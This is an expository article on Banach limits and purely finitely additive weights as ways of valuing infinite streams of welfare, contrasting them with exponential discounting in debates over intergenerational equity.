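# Banach limits and purely finitely additive weights for valuing an infinite future

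## Infinite streams, discounting and the search for equal weights

A Banach limit, named after the Polish mathematician Stefan Banach, is a rule that assigns an endless sequence of numbers a single value that stays the same when the whole sequence moves one place earlier. In welfare economics the numbers are levels of welfare at successive dates, and such a rule is attractive because it counts no date more than another. Banach limits belong to a wider family, the purely finitely additive weights, which give the future as a whole a weight of one and each single date a weight of zero. This is the only combination that gives infinitely many dates the same weight. The reason is easier to see by starting with exponential discounting, the method economists ordinarily use.

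To judge a policy with very long-term consequences, a government has to compare welfare at different dates. Restricting carbon emissions, for example, imposes costs on people alive today for the benefit of people who will live much later. A *utility stream* is an infinite list of welfare levels x = (x₀, x₁, x₂, …), where x₀ is welfare now, x₁ is welfare at the next date, and so on. Each entry can also represent the welfare of a generation. Lauwers (2014), in *The axiomatic approach to the ranking of infinite streams*, takes xₜ to be the average well-being of generation t, assumes a constant population, and ignores inequality within a generation. Each stream is bounded, meaning that all its entries lie between a fixed floor and a fixed ceiling.

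The list never ends because nobody knows of a last date, and any cut-off leaves out everyone who lives after it. Humanity could go extinct, but *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) points out that even with a constant chance of extinction each year, uncertainty about how small that chance is can make the expected length of the future infinite.

The *shift* of a stream is the stream with its first entry dropped and the rest moved one date earlier, so the shift of (x₀, x₁, x₂, …) is (x₁, x₂, x₃, …). For example, the shift of (5, 1, 1, 1, …) is (1, 1, 1, …), and the shift of (1, 0, 1, 0, …) is (0, 1, 0, 1, …). The last two streams both alternate between good and bad dates and differ only in which comes first. Someone who cares equally about all dates would presumably want to call them equally good, and both have a long-run average of one half.

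### Exponential discounting

Simply adding up the entries does not work. The streams (1, 1, 1, …) and (2, 2, 2, …) both sum to infinity, although everyone is better off in the stream of twos. The usual remedy is to choose a discount factor d between 0 and 1 and to multiply the welfare of each date by a higher power of d the later it comes:

V(x) = (1 − d) · (x₀ + d·x₁ + d²·x₂ + d³·x₃ + …)

More compactly, the value is (1 − d) times the sum of dᵗxₜ over all dates t. The powers of d add up to 1/(1 − d), so multiplying by (1 − d) makes the weights add up to one, and a constant stream (5, 5, 5, …) has the value 5. The value of a bounded stream is always finite.

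Under this formula the weights fall by the same proportion at every step. Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, explained why one would want that. If the discount rate were higher for the first fifty years than afterwards, Ramsey's contemporaries would have compared enjoyments in 2000 and 2050 at the lower rate, but people alive in 2000 would compare them at the higher one, so the generations would disagree about the same choice. Ramsey also distinguished discounting welfare from discounting money. A person may value next year's pound less because they expect to be richer by then, but that is no reason to value next year's happiness less.

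Discounting by a constant proportion still gives dates very unequal weights. With d = 0.99, date 0 has a weight of 0.01 and date 100 a weight of 0.01 × 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.0037, which is 37% as much. *The Cesàro average criterion on infinite utility streams and its extensions* (Nakamura, 2026) takes the same figure from Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of the economics of climate change. Date 1,000 has roughly 1/23,000 of the weight of date 0. The first hundred dates together have 63% of the total weight, and the infinitely many later dates share the rest.

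Shifting a stream by one date can change its discounted value. With discount factor d, the stream (1, 0, 1, 0, …) is worth (1 − d)(1 + d² + d⁴ + …) = 1/(1 + d), or 0.5025 when d = 0.99. The shifted stream (0, 1, 0, 1, …) is worth d/(1 + d), or 0.4975. A discount factor closer to 1 narrows the gap, but no factor below 1 closes it. At d = 1 the formula breaks down because 1 − d is zero and the sum it multiplies may be infinite.

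### The moral dispute

Many moral philosophers have thought such weights indefensible. In *The Methods of Ethics*, Sidgwick (1907) held that the time at which someone lives cannot affect what their happiness is worth "from a universal point of view", except insofar as our effects on posterity, and even posterity's existence, are less certain. Ramsey called the discounting of later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and attributed it to weakness of imagination, though he also worked out the discounted case in the same paper. The view is not confined to utilitarians. Mogensen (2019) observes in *‘The only ethical argument for positive δ’?* that John Rawls, perhaps their best-known critic, also rejected discounting for time alone.

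Mogensen traces much of the dispute between Stern and William Nordhaus over climate policy to their choices about discounting. Nordhaus discounted future welfare at 1.5% a year, while Stern used 0.1%, and only to allow for the risk of extinction. Welfare a century from now has less than a quarter of the weight of present welfare at Nordhaus's rate, and about nine tenths at Stern's.

Defenders of discounting mostly reply that treating generations equally would demand too much sacrifice from the early ones. Arrow (1995), in *Intergenerational Equity and the Rate of Discount in Long-Term Social Investment*, imagines an investment open only to the first generation, in which every unit given up yields a small return to each later generation forever. If all generations count equally, the gains to infinitely many people outweigh the first generation's finite loss, so however much it gives up, short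 of everything, it should give up more. Arrow concedes that the example is artificial and turns to a standard model in which every generation can invest. Without discounting, the best savings rate in that model is 1/θ, where θ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people grow richer. The estimates he cites put θ at 1.5 or less, which means saving at least two thirds of income. Ramsey had already met this difficulty in his own illustration, where a family with £500 a year should save about £300 of it. Arrow thinks the strain unacceptable and tentatively concludes that welfare should be discounted at about 1% a year, a factor of roughly 0.99.

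The argument is less decisive than it may seem. By the same formula, a θ of 4 lowers the savings rate to a quarter without discounting, and θ is usually taken to express aversion to inequality between dates, which is partly a moral matter. Lauwers also objects that Arrow assumes the future never gets worse. He describes a forest that n generations use sparingly, each with a welfare of 0.1. The next n generations cut it at full rate, each with a welfare of 1, after which the forest dies out and welfare is zero forever. Moderate cutting would have given every generation 0.25. With d = 0.99 and n = 80, destroying the forest has a discounted value of about 0.30, higher than the 0.25 from moderate cutting.

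A different defence appeals to partiality. People may care more about their children than about their grandchildren, and more about their grandchildren than about remoter descendants, so perhaps a generation may give less weight to those who come later. One objection is that a person's place in time cannot lower their moral status. Mogensen replies that he cares more about his wife than about strangers without thinking that strangers have a lower status. This seems right, but it is compatible with what Sidgwick said. These weights belong to one generation's point of view, and the generation of 2100 would have its own set, centred on itself. They do not show how good a stream is from a point of view that belongs to no particular generation.

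Tjalling Koopmans, the economist who did most to formalize discounting, said he preferred, on ethical grounds, to treat generations neutrally. Yet he proved that any complete ranking of bounded streams must take the discounted form if it satisfies five postulates, which Lauwers sets out. Three of them are that small changes in a stream do not abruptly change the ranking, that two streams with the same first entry rank as they would without it, and that a change in the first entry alone sometimes matters. Koopmans later said of the impatience this implies, "Perhaps a pity, but not a sin." Anyone less willing to accept that impatience has to say what equal weights would look like.

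### Why equal weights do not add up

Sets of dates can have weights, as single dates do. The weight of the even dates, for instance, is the value of the stream (1, 0, 1, 0, …), which has a 1 at every even date and a 0 elsewhere. Under exponential discounting with d = ½, the dates have weights ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, so the even dates weigh ½ + ⅛ + 1/32 + … = ⅔ and the odd dates weigh ⅓.

Weights are *finitely additive* if the combined weight of any two sets with no date in common is the sum of their weights. For example, the even dates weigh ⅔ and the odd dates ⅓, so together they weigh 1. Applying the rule repeatedly extends it to any finite number of sets that share no dates. Weights are *countably additive* if the rule also holds for an infinite list of such sets. The weight of any set, even an infinite one, is then the sum of the weights of its individual dates, which is how the ⅔ for the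 even dates was calculated.

Countably additive weights that total one cannot treat all dates equally. If every date had the same weight c, the total would be c + c + c + …. This sum is zero if c is zero. If c is positive, the sum is infinite, because the first n dates weigh nc, which grows without limit. If c is negative, the sum is minus infinity. Dong-Xuan and Bich (2024), in *Dynamic choices, temporal invariance and variational discounting*, consider this clear enough to state without proof, and then drop the axiom that had confined them to countably additive weights.

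The proof needs countable additivity only to exclude c = 0. Finite additivity is enough to exclude a positive c, because any finite number of dates greater than 1/c would together outweigh the whole future. If c = 0, each date weighs nothing, but concluding that all of them together weigh nothing requires adding infinitely many terms. Someone who accepts only finite additivity need not take that step.

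A small example shows that the step can fail. Suppose every finite set of dates has weight 0, and every set that leaves out only finitely many dates has weight 1. Any two sets of weight 1 overlap, so the weights of disjoint sets never add up to more than 1, and finite additivity holds. But each date has weight 0, while the set of all dates has weight 1. The rule is incomplete. For example, it leaves the weight of the set of even dates undefined, because that set is infinite and also leaves out infinitely many dates.

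A *discount structure* leaves no such gaps. It is a rule μ that gives a weight μ(A) to every set of dates A and meets these conditions:

- μ(A) is never negative;
- μ(A ∪ B) = μ(A) + μ(B) whenever A and B have no date in common;
- the set of all dates has weight 1.

The term "discount structure" comes from Dong-Xuan and Bich, who list additivity and a total weight of one. The weights must also be non-negative, since a gain at a date with negative weight would count as a loss. The exponential weights with d = ½ form a countably additive discount structure, but the definition requires only finite additivity.

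### Anonymity and the Pareto principles

Equal treatment can also be stated as a condition on the ranking of streams, without using weights. *Finite anonymity* is the principle that rearranging the welfare levels of finitely many generations leaves a stream equally good. For example, (3, 1, 2, 2, 2, …) and (1, 3, 2, 2, 2, …) are equally good because only two generations have changed places. Exponential discounting violates the principle, though only slightly in this case. With d = 0.99, the stream that starts with 3 is worth 0.0002 more. Dong-Xuan and Bich call the same principle patience. The principle does not settle how (1, 0, 1, 0, …) compares with its shift, because infinitely many generations would have to move to turn one into the other.

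A ranking on which all streams are equally good satisfies finite anonymity but is useless, so economists add some version of Vilfredo Pareto's principle that a change is an improvement if some people gain and no one loses. *Strong Pareto* applies even if only one person gains, so it ranks (1, 0, 0, 0, …) above (0, 0, 0, 0, …). Exponential discounting satisfies it because every date has a positive weight. *Weak Pareto* applies only where everyone gains. It ranks (1, ½, ⅓, ¼, …) above the stream of zeros, even though the gains shrink towards zero. *Uniform Pareto* applies only where everyone gains by at least some fixed positive amount, as in the move from the stream of zeros to (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, …).

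Strong Pareto implies weak Pareto, which in turn implies uniform Pareto. With a finite number of generations, weak and uniform Pareto would be equivalent, because the smallest gain would serve as the fixed amount. Peter Diamond showed in 1965 that no complete and continuous ranking can satisfy both strong Pareto and finite anonymity, so Nakamura settles for uniform Pareto.

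## Weights that vanish on every finite set of dates

A discount structure is *purely finitely additive* if each date has weight zero. Every finite set of dates then has weight zero, and every set that leaves out only finitely many dates has weight one, as under the incomplete rule in the previous section. A purely finitely additive discount structure completes that rule by also giving weights to sets such as the even dates. Adding or removing finitely many dates never changes a set's weight.

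### Valuing a stream

With such weights it is no use multiplying each entry of a stream by the weight of its date and adding up, because every product is zero. Instead one groups the dates by their level of welfare. Suppose a stream takes only finitely many levels a₁, …, aₙ, and let Aᵢ be the set of dates at which welfare is aᵢ. Its value is

V(x) = a₁·μ(A₁) + a₂·μ(A₂) + … + aₙ·μ(Aₙ)

Suppose a stream has welfare 3 at even dates and 1 at odd dates. Its value is 3 times the weight of the even dates plus the weight of the odd dates, or 2 if each set has weight one half.

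To value a stream with infinitely many levels, we first round every entry down to a multiple of 1/n. Since the stream is bounded, the rounded stream has only finitely many levels, and the formula applies to it. Rounding moves each entry by less than 1/n, so finer rounding changes the value by at most 1/n. As n grows, the values therefore converge to a number V(x), the integral of the stream against μ. *Sums, rearrangements, and norms* (2010) explains that this method works because functions with finitely many levels can uniformly approximate any bounded function as closely as one likes.

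The stream (0, ½, ⅔, ¾, …) has the entry t/(t + 1) at date t. Rounded down to tenths, it equals 0.9 from date 9 onward. Those dates have total weight one and the nine earlier dates have weight zero, so the rounded stream is worth 0.9. Rounding down to hundredths gives 0.99 and to thousandths gives 0.999, so the stream itself is worth 1. By the same reasoning, every purely finitely additive discount structure values a convergent stream at its limit. The value of a stream that does not converge lies between its lower and upper limits, the lowest and highest levels that it keeps approaching at arbitrarily late dates.

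If the weights are countably additive, the procedure gives the usual weighted sum of the entries. *Finitely additive measures on Boolean algebras* (2025) proves a general version of this for bounded functions, where the integral agrees with the Lebesgue integral. *Localizing Weak Convergence in L∞* (2018) warns that such integrals need care without countable additivity. Consider the streams that are 0 before date n and 1 from date n on. As n grows, the entry at any given date eventually becomes 0 and stays there, so the streams approach (0, 0, 0, …) date by date. But under purely finitely additive weights, each of these streams is worth 1, while the stream of zeros is worth 0.

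One can also recover the weights from the valuation. Let V be *linear* (the value of a sum is the sum of the values, and doubling a stream doubles its value), *monotone* (a stream that is at least as high at every date has at least as high a value) and *normalised* (the constant stream of ones is worth 1). Let μ(A) be the value of the stream with a 1 at every date in A and a 0 elsewhere. Then μ is a discount structure, and integrating against it gives back V. For streams with finitely many levels, this follows from linearity. Monotonicity extends the result to all other streams, since two streams that differ by at most 1/n at every date have values that differ by at most 1/n.

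### The equivalence with finite anonymity

A linear, monotone and normalised valuation satisfies finite anonymity exactly when its weights are purely finitely additive.

Suppose first that it satisfies finite anonymity. Exchanging date 0 with date t turns (1, 0, 0, …) into the stream whose only 1 is at date t, so the two streams have the same value. Every date therefore has the same weight, which must be zero by the argument in the previous section.

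If every date has weight zero, rearranging a stream at finitely many dates leaves its value unchanged. The difference between the new stream and the old one is a finite sum of streams that are each zero except at a single date. Each of these has value zero, so by linearity the difference does too.

The second half of the proof does not require the change to be a rearrangement, so any change at finitely many dates leaves the value unchanged. For example, a stream with welfare −1,000 for the first million dates and 1 ever after is as good as (1, 1, 1, …). Finite anonymity alone requires only indifference to which generation suffers, but under a linear valuation it also implies indifference to whether finitely many generations suffer at all.

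This result depends on linearity. The rule that values a stream at its greatest lower bound is monotone and normalised, and it satisfies finite anonymity. But it values (0, 1, 1, 1, …) at 0 and (1, 1, 1, …) at 1, so a single generation can make a difference. The rule is not linear, because (1, 0, 1, 0, …) and its shift (0, 1, 0, 1, …) are each worth 0 while their sum is worth 1.

The same rule is a counterexample to a result that Dong-Xuan and Bich attribute to Rébillé's *Patience in some non-additive models*. As they report it, if a ranking satisfies finite anonymity and six axioms weaker than linearity, there is a set of purely finitely additive discount structures such that the ranking values each stream at the lowest value any of them gives it. The lowest-level rule meets all six axioms but gives (0, 1, 1, 1, …) the value 0, while every such discount structure gives it the value 1. Dong-Xuan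 and Bich's own theorem avoids the problem by using a stronger condition. It requires that if adding a project's gains and losses to a stream does not make it worse, then adding them with finitely many dates rearranged does not make it worse either. The lowest-level rule violates this condition. Adding a loss of 1 at date 1 to (0, 1, 1, 1, …) leaves the lowest level at 0, but adding the same loss at date 0 lowers it to −1.

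### Splitting a discount structure in two

Some discount structures give positive weight to single dates, but those weights sum to less than the total. Yosida and Hewitt (1952), in *Finitely additive measures*, proved that every discount structure can be written in exactly one way as the sum of a countably additive part and a purely finitely additive part. Traynor (1972), in *A General Hewitt-Yosida Decomposition*, extended the theorem to weights that need not be numbers, but the proof for dates is short.

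Let wₜ be the weight of date t. Any finite set of dates weighs at most one, so the weights wₜ sum to at most one. The countably additive part gives each set A the sum of wₜ over the dates in A, and the other part gives A the rest of μ(A). This remainder is never negative, because A weighs at least as much as its first n dates for every n. It is zero for each individual date, so the second part is purely finitely additive. The split is unique because a purely finitely additive part gives no weight to any individual date. The countably additive part must therefore give each date t its full weight wₜ, and these weights determine its value on every set.

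Drugeon and Ha-Huy (2022), in *An α−MaxMin Axiomatisation of Temporally-Biased Multiple Discounts*, write the split as (1 − λ)ω + λφ, where ω is a countably additive discount structure, φ is a purely finitely additive one, and λ is a number between 0 and 1. The value of a stream is then

V(x) = (1 − λ)·(ω₀x₀ + ω₁x₁ + ω₂x₂ + …) + λ·φ(x)

where φ(x) is the integral of x against φ. Drugeon and Ha-Huy use such mixtures to evaluate the near and the distant future together.

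Suppose λ is 0.4 and ω is exponential discounting with d = ½. Date 0 then weighs 0.3, date 1 weighs 0.15, and all the single dates together weigh 0.6, which leaves 0.4 that belongs to no single date. The dates from 10 on weigh about 0.4006, and the dates from any later point on still weigh at least 0.4. A stream with welfare 10 at the first three dates and 2 afterwards has a discounted value of 10 × ⅞ + 2 × ⅛ = 9, and φ gives it the value 2, so it is worth 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.2. Finite anonymity would require λ = 1, and the stream would then be worth 2.

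### Monotone continuity

Economists who want ordinary discounting have to exclude the leftover weight, which they do with an axiom called *monotone continuity*. Suppose that a stream x is better than some constant stream, and take a sequence of sets of dates, each contained in the one before, with no date common to all of them, such as the sets "from date n on". If the entries of x on the nth set are replaced by some fixed level k, however terrible, the axiom requires that the altered stream still be better than the constant one once n is large enough.

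Compare the stream x = (1, 1, 1, …) with the stream (½, ½, ½, …), and suppose welfare in x falls to −100 from date n on. Under exponential discounting with d = 0.99, the altered x is worth 1 − 101 × 0.99ⁿ, which exceeds the second stream's value of ½ when n is at least 529. Under purely finitely additive weights, the altered x is worth −100 for every n, so it always ranks below the second stream.

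For the linear valuations considered here, the axiom holds exactly when λ = 0. If λ = 0, the weights are countably additive, so the weight of the shrinking sets tends to zero, and so does the effect of the change. If λ is positive, the dates from n on weigh at least λ, however large n is. Replacing the payoffs of (1, 1, 1, …) from date n on with k = −1/λ therefore lowers its value to −λ or less, which is below the constant stream's value of ½.

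Monotone continuity comes from the theory of choice under uncertainty, where the weights are probabilities and the sets are events. Marinacci, Maccheroni and colleagues (2003), in *Monotone Continuous Multiple Priors*, credit the axiom to Villegas (1964) and Arrow (1970), and show that it is the behavioural equivalent of countable additivity. Chateauneuf and Ventura, in *G-continuity, impatience and G-cores of exact games*, describe the part of the weights that violates continuity as "pathological". Dong-Xuan and Bich call the axiom a technical assumption, but they also identify it as the reason their main criterion cannot treat all dates equally.

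Brown and Lewis, in *Myopic Economic Agents*, study a closely related property called weak myopia. An agent is *weakly myopic* if, whenever they prefer x to y, they still prefer x after a constant benefit is added to y from a late enough date onward. A linear, monotone and normalised valuation has this property exactly when λ is zero, so weak myopia and monotone continuity are equivalent in this setting.

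A continuity axiom requires small changes to a stream to have small effects on its value, so what it rules out depends on which changes count as small. Andrade, Bastianello and Orrillo (2026), in *Future-blindness and the product topology*, compare several definitions. One counts two streams as close only if their entries are uniformly close across all dates, so a gain of 1 at a single date is as large a change at date 10,000 as at date 10. This kind of continuity admits every discount structure, including the purely finitely additive ones. Another, which corresponds to Brown and Lewis's myopia, admits only countably additive weights. A third counts streams as close if they are close at some finite number of dates, whatever happens at the others, and the only linear valuations it admits are those that ignore everything after some date. It excludes even exponential discounting, because with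 d = ½, a stream that gives 0 before date n and 2ⁿ at every date from n on is worth exactly 1 however large n is.

Andrade and colleagues quote the economist Lars-Gunnar Svensson, who wrote in 1980 that a continuity assumption "also reflects a value judgement". This seems right for monotone continuity applied to dates. It is at least plausible that the shrinking sets become negligible when they are events, but when they are stretches of the future, each contains infinitely many generations, and whether those generations are negligible is in dispute. In the example with d = 0.99, the axiom is satisfied because 529 good dates followed by misery for everyone else rank above a permanent level of ½.

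The theory of markets offers a better argument for the axiom. Andrade and colleagues recall that Truman Bewley proved in 1972 that an equilibrium exists in markets with infinitely many goods, assuming the continuity that corresponds to myopia, and that Aloisio Araujo later showed myopia to be necessary for such a result. But these theorems concern traders' preferences and do not settle how a society should value its future. Giving up monotone continuity also does not commit anyone to ignoring the present. It allows λ to be positive, but only finite anonymity forces λ to equal one.

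### Ultrafilter weights

The simplest complete examples of purely finitely additive weights use only the numbers 0 and 1. They rest on a *non-principal ultrafilter*, which is a way of declaring some sets of dates "large". Toby Ord, who calls it a free ultrafilter in *Evaluating the Infinite*, sets out the conditions:

- every set that leaves out only finitely many dates is large;
- every set that contains a large set is large;
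- the dates that two large sets have in common form a large set;
- of any set and its complement, exactly one is large.

A set weighs 1 if it is large and 0 if it is not. This weight is finitely additive. Two sets with no date in common cannot both be large, because their intersection, the empty set, would then be large, and so would its complement. If one of them is large, their union contains it and is also large, so the union weighs 1, the sum of the two weights. If neither is large, both complements are large, and so is their intersection. That intersection is the complement of the union, so the union weighs 0. Each single date weighs 0 because the set of all other dates is large.

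Under these weights, a stream with finitely many levels is worth the level it takes on a large set of dates. Either the set of even dates is large or the set of odd dates is. In the first case, (1, 0, 1, 0, …) is worth 1 and its shift (0, 1, 0, 1, …) is worth 0, and in the second case these values are reversed. The valuation is linear and satisfies finite anonymity, yet shifting this stream by one date changes its value by as much as possible. Finite anonymity therefore does not guarantee shift invariance, the property that defines a Banach limit.

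Vanishing on every finite set of dates is easily confused with shift invariance. Marinacci (1998), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Complete Patience and Time Invariance*, first describes time invariance as meaning that payoffs in any finite number of periods do not matter. His formal axiom, however, requires every stream to be as good as its shift. Ultrafilter weights fit the informal description but violate the axiom.

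Averaging finitely many ultrafilter weights does not make them shift-invariant. If one ultrafilter makes the even dates large and another the odd dates, their average gives each set a weight of one half, but it still fails when the dates are divided into three sets by their remainder on division by 3. Shift invariance would require each of these sets to have a weight of one third. Each ultrafilter makes exactly one of the three large, so two ultrafilters leave at least one set with zero weight. The same argument, using remainders on division by k + 1, applies to an average of any k ultrafilters.

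These weights are disturbing because a small share of the dates can settle a comparison. If one stream is better than another by at least 0.1 throughout some large set, it has the higher value, whatever happens at the other dates. Suppose the even dates are large, so that welfare at the odd dates doesn't count. Then either the multiples of 4 or the remaining even dates are large, but not both, and whichever half is large is decisive by itself. After ten such divisions, starting from all dates, the decisive set contains one date in 1,024, and it remains decisive without its first million members. Some ultrafilters make the dates 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, … large. A stream with welfare 1 at those dates and 0 at all others is then worth 1, although its long-run average is 0.

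If there were only finitely many dates, repeatedly dividing the large set would end at one date whose welfare alone determined the value of every stream. With infinitely many dates, the divisions never end and no date belongs to every large set, so no generation is decisive, although ever sparser collections of generations are. No one can find out which collections these are. The existence of a non-principal ultrafilter depends on the axiom of choice, and Ord concedes that no finite description picks out a particular one, so some values remain arbitrary and unknowable. Stipulating that the even dates form a large set would leave open whether the multiples of 4 do, and any finite number of stipulations would leave other sets undecided in the same way.

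Other purely finitely additive weights also make the remote future decisive, because the dates from n on have total weight one for every n. But they need not concentrate the weight on ever thinner sets. For example, the even dates and the odd dates can each have total weight one half.

Exchanging every even date with the odd date that follows it turns (1, 0, 1, 0, …) into its shift, so a shift-invariant valuation ranks the two streams equally. But no linear, monotone and normalised valuation is indifferent to all rearrangements, including those that move infinitely many generations. If one were, the even dates, the multiples of 4 and the remaining even dates would all have the same weight w, because rearrangements can turn the first set into either of the others. The even dates are made up of the other two sets, so w = 2w and w is zero. The odd dates would also have zero weight, and so would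 the whole future, which contradicts normalisation. Marinacci calls indifference to all rearrangements "naive patience" and shows that, together with axioms that include a preference for smoothing welfare over time, it leads to ranking streams by their lower limits. That ranking places (1, 0, 1, 0, …) no higher than a stream of zeros. Linear valuations can satisfy shift invariance, which is a weaker requirement.

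## Banach limits and invariance under a shift in time

A *Banach limit* is a linear, monotone and normalised valuation that gives every stream the same value as its shift:

V(x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = V(x₁, x₂, x₃, …)

*Vector-Valued Banach Limits and Vector-Valued Almost Convergence* (2018) traces the definition to a book that Banach published in 1932, which extended limits from convergent sequences to all bounded ones. Some authors, including Dong-Xuan and Bich, use the name Banach–Mazur limit. In terms of weights, invariance means that moving a set of dates one date later doesn't change its weight, and Marinacci proves that the two versions are equivalent. The next section shows that such valuations exist, but many of their properties follow from the definition alone.

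### What follows from the definition

Shifting (1, 0, 0, …) gives the stream of zeros, which is worth 0, so date 0 has weight zero. Shifting (0, 1, 0, 0, …) gives (1, 0, 0, …), so date 1 has weight zero too, and the same step works for every later date. Jerison (1957), in *The set of all generalized limits of bounded sequences*, considered it obvious that shift invariance makes the value independent of any single entry.

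Every Banach limit is therefore purely finitely additive. Like all such valuations, it satisfies finite anonymity and assigns each stream a value between the stream's lower and upper limits. *Invariant Sublinear Expectations* (2024) adds that if the welfare levels of two streams differ by at most 0.01 from some date onward, their values differ by at most 0.01, however far apart the streams were before that date.

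Ultrafilter weights share these properties, but they value (1, 0, 1, 0, …) at either 0 or 1, whereas a Banach limit must value it at ½. Adding the stream to its shift (0, 1, 0, 1, …) gives (1, 1, 1, …), which is worth 1, and the two streams have the same value by shift invariance, so each is worth ½. Similarly, if a stream repeats every p dates, adding it to its first p − 1 shifts gives a constant stream whose level is the total welfare of one cycle, so the original stream is worth the average welfare over a cycle. For example, (3, 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, …) is worth 2, and the set of dates that are multiples of k has weight 1/k.

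Shifting the stream (0, x₀, x₁, …) by one date gives x, so putting a zero in front of x leaves its value under a Banach limit unchanged. Putting a million zeros in front of x also leaves its value unchanged. Under exponential discounting, each added zero multiplies the value by the discount factor d.

Comparing the two rules shows why a Banach limit can ignore delay. Let Sx be the shift of x, and let w be the weight of date 0. Exponential discounting satisfies the equation

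V(x) = w·x₀ + (1 − w)·V(Sx)

with w = 1 − d. The shift therefore changes the value by w·(V(Sx) − x₀). As long as w is positive, dropping a first entry that is worse than what follows raises the value, and dropping a better one lowers it. The change is zero for every stream only if w is zero, and the equation then reduces to V(x) = V(Sx).

The equation also shows that the two rules are closely related. If w is positive, applying it repeatedly gives date 0 the weight w, date 1 the weight w(1 − w), date 2 the weight w(1 − w)², and so on, which are the exponential weights. Dong-Xuan and Bich describe these weights similarly, as those that stay the same when date 0 is removed and the remaining weights are scaled up to total one again. Banach limits also have this property, but they need no rescaling because date 0 has zero weight.

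The future must also be infinite. With only 100 dates, moving every entry one date earlier would leave the last date empty, and something would have to fill it. In an infinite stream, every date still has an entry after the move, and only the first entry is lost.

### The range of possible values

Shift invariance settles the value of every repeating stream, but it leaves the value of many others open. How open depends on the stream's window averages, the mean welfare over T successive dates starting anywhere. For each T, take the highest window average (strictly, the least upper bound) over all starting dates j, and let T grow:

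M(x) = lim sup_j (xⱼ + xⱼ₊₁ + … + xⱼ₊T₋₁)/T, as T → ∞

Here "sup_j" stands for the highest value over all j, and "lim" for the limit as T grows. Let m(x) be the corresponding limit of the lowest window averages. Sucheston (1967) proved in *Banach Limits* that M(x) and m(x) are the highest and lowest values that Banach limits assign to x.

No Banach limit can exceed M(x). Fix T and replace each entry of x by the average of that entry and the T − 1 entries after it. The new stream is the average of x and its first T − 1 shifts, all of which have the same value, so it is worth as much as x. Its entries are the window averages of x, so by monotonicity it is worth no more than the highest of them. This bound holds for every T and therefore in the limit as T grows. The same argument with the lowest window averages shows that no Banach limit can fall below m(x).

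The limits exist because a window of length kT consists of k windows of length T, so its average cannot exceed the highest average for length T. Lengths that are not multiples of T leave a remainder whose effect vanishes as the window grows. Sucheston shows that, for each end of the range, some Banach limit reaches it, using the Hahn–Banach theorem, which extends a linear valuation from some streams to all of them. Every value in between occurs too, because a weighted average of two Banach limits is a Banach limit.

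Lorentz, in *A Contribution to the Theory of Divergent Sequences*, had found the same range in 1948, using averages of any finite selection of shifts, whereas Sucheston needs only successive ones. Lorentz was mainly interested in streams to which every Banach limit gives the same value, which he called *almost convergent*. He proved that a stream is almost convergent exactly when its window averages approach one number uniformly, meaning that for any margin of error there is a length beyond which every window, wherever it starts, has an average within that margin of the number.

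All repeating streams are almost convergent. So is the stream with welfare 5 + cos t at date t, although it never repeats exactly because 2π is irrational. The sum of the cosines over a window stays bounded however long the window is, so their average tends to zero and the stream is worth 5. A stream with welfare 1 at the square numbers 0, 1, 4, 9, … and 0 elsewhere is worth 0, because a long window contains few squares relative to its length.

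The running averages are the averages of the windows that start at date 0. An almost convergent stream therefore has a long-run average, and every Banach limit values the stream at that average. A stream can also have a long-run average without being almost convergent.

### Rare gaps that grow longer

Consider a stream with welfare 1 at every date except in certain gaps, where welfare is 0. For each n = 1, 2, 3, …, a gap of n dates starts at date 4ⁿ, so the first gap is date 4, the second is dates 16 and 17, and the third is dates 64 to 66. The first million dates contain only 45 zeros, so their average welfare is 0.999955, and the long-run average is 1.

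Yet for every T, some gap contains T zeros in a row, so the lowest window average is 0. The highest is 1 because the stretches of ones between the gaps also grow without limit. Depending on which Banach limit is used, this stream can therefore have any value from 0 to 1.

One Banach limit that gives the value 0 takes the average welfare in each gap and then a generalised limit of these averages, such as the one an ultrafilter supplies. It values every bounded stream this way, using the same gap dates. Shifting a stream by one period replaces only one of the n entries in the nth average, so the effect of the shift shrinks to zero as n grows, as a Banach limit requires. But the rule gives total weight one to the gap dates, which make up about one in 22,000 of the first million dates and an ever smaller share later.

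Shift invariance thus removes only part of what was disturbing about ultrafilter weights. A very sparse set of dates can still settle every comparison if it contains runs of successive dates of every length, because by Sucheston's formula some Banach limit gives a set weight one exactly when it contains such runs. This rules out the powers of 2 as a decisive set, but not the gaps. One response is to admit only the Banach limits that agree with the long-run average wherever it exists. Nakamura derives valuations of this kind from axioms, and they all give the stream with gaps the value 1.

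Banach limits normally disagree about a stream's value, even though the stream with gaps may look contrived. Connor (1990) proved this for streams of zeros and ones in *Almost none of the sequences of 0's and 1's are almost convergent*, where "almost none" means with probability zero under fair coin tosses. If a fair coin toss decides whether welfare at each date is 0 or 1, then with probability one the stream has a long-run average of ½ but also contains runs of zeros and runs of ones of every length, so its value can be anything from 0 to 1, depending on the Banach limit.

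Banach limits can also give different values for a stream that changes gradually. Lorentz proved that if the change from one date to the next tends to zero, a stream is almost convergent only if it converges in the ordinary sense. Suppose a civilisation's welfare at date t is ½ + ½ sin √t, which rises and falls in ever longer cycles. Its long-run average is ½. But there are arbitrarily long periods when welfare stays close to 1, and equally long ones when it stays close to 0, so the values that Banach limits assign to the stream again range from 0 to 1.

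Statistical convergence fits the stream with gaps better. A stream *converges statistically* to a level if, for every positive distance, the share of dates at which welfare is further than that from the level tends to zero in the long run. The stream with gaps converges statistically to 1. *Generalized almost statistical convergence* (2019) points out that neither almost convergence nor statistical convergence implies the other. The stream (1, 0, 1, 0, …) is almost convergent but does not converge statistically.

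### Are all dates treated equally?

Dong-Xuan and Bich regard shift invariance as a mark of patience. Banach limits treat all dates equally in the sense that each date has the same weight and exchanging the welfare of any two generations makes no difference. A stronger form of equal treatment would be indifference to every rearrangement, including those that move infinitely many generations. The previous section showed that no linear, monotone and normalised valuation can achieve this, because the even dates and the multiples of 4 would need the same weight.

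Banach limits give these two sets different weights, so the value of a stream depends on the order of its dates. A stream with a gain of 1 at every second date and nothing at the others has value ½. If the gains move to every fourth date and the zeros fill the dates in between, no gain is lost, but the value falls to ¼. The value falls to 0 if the gains move to the square numbers, and rises to 1 if the zeros move there and the gains take all the other dates. These streams are all almost convergent, so all Banach limits agree on the value of each.

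Marinacci argues against requiring indifference to all rearrangements by considering one that moves gains from every second date to every fourth. The gains then come half as often, and he thinks a sensible notion of patience should take account of that.

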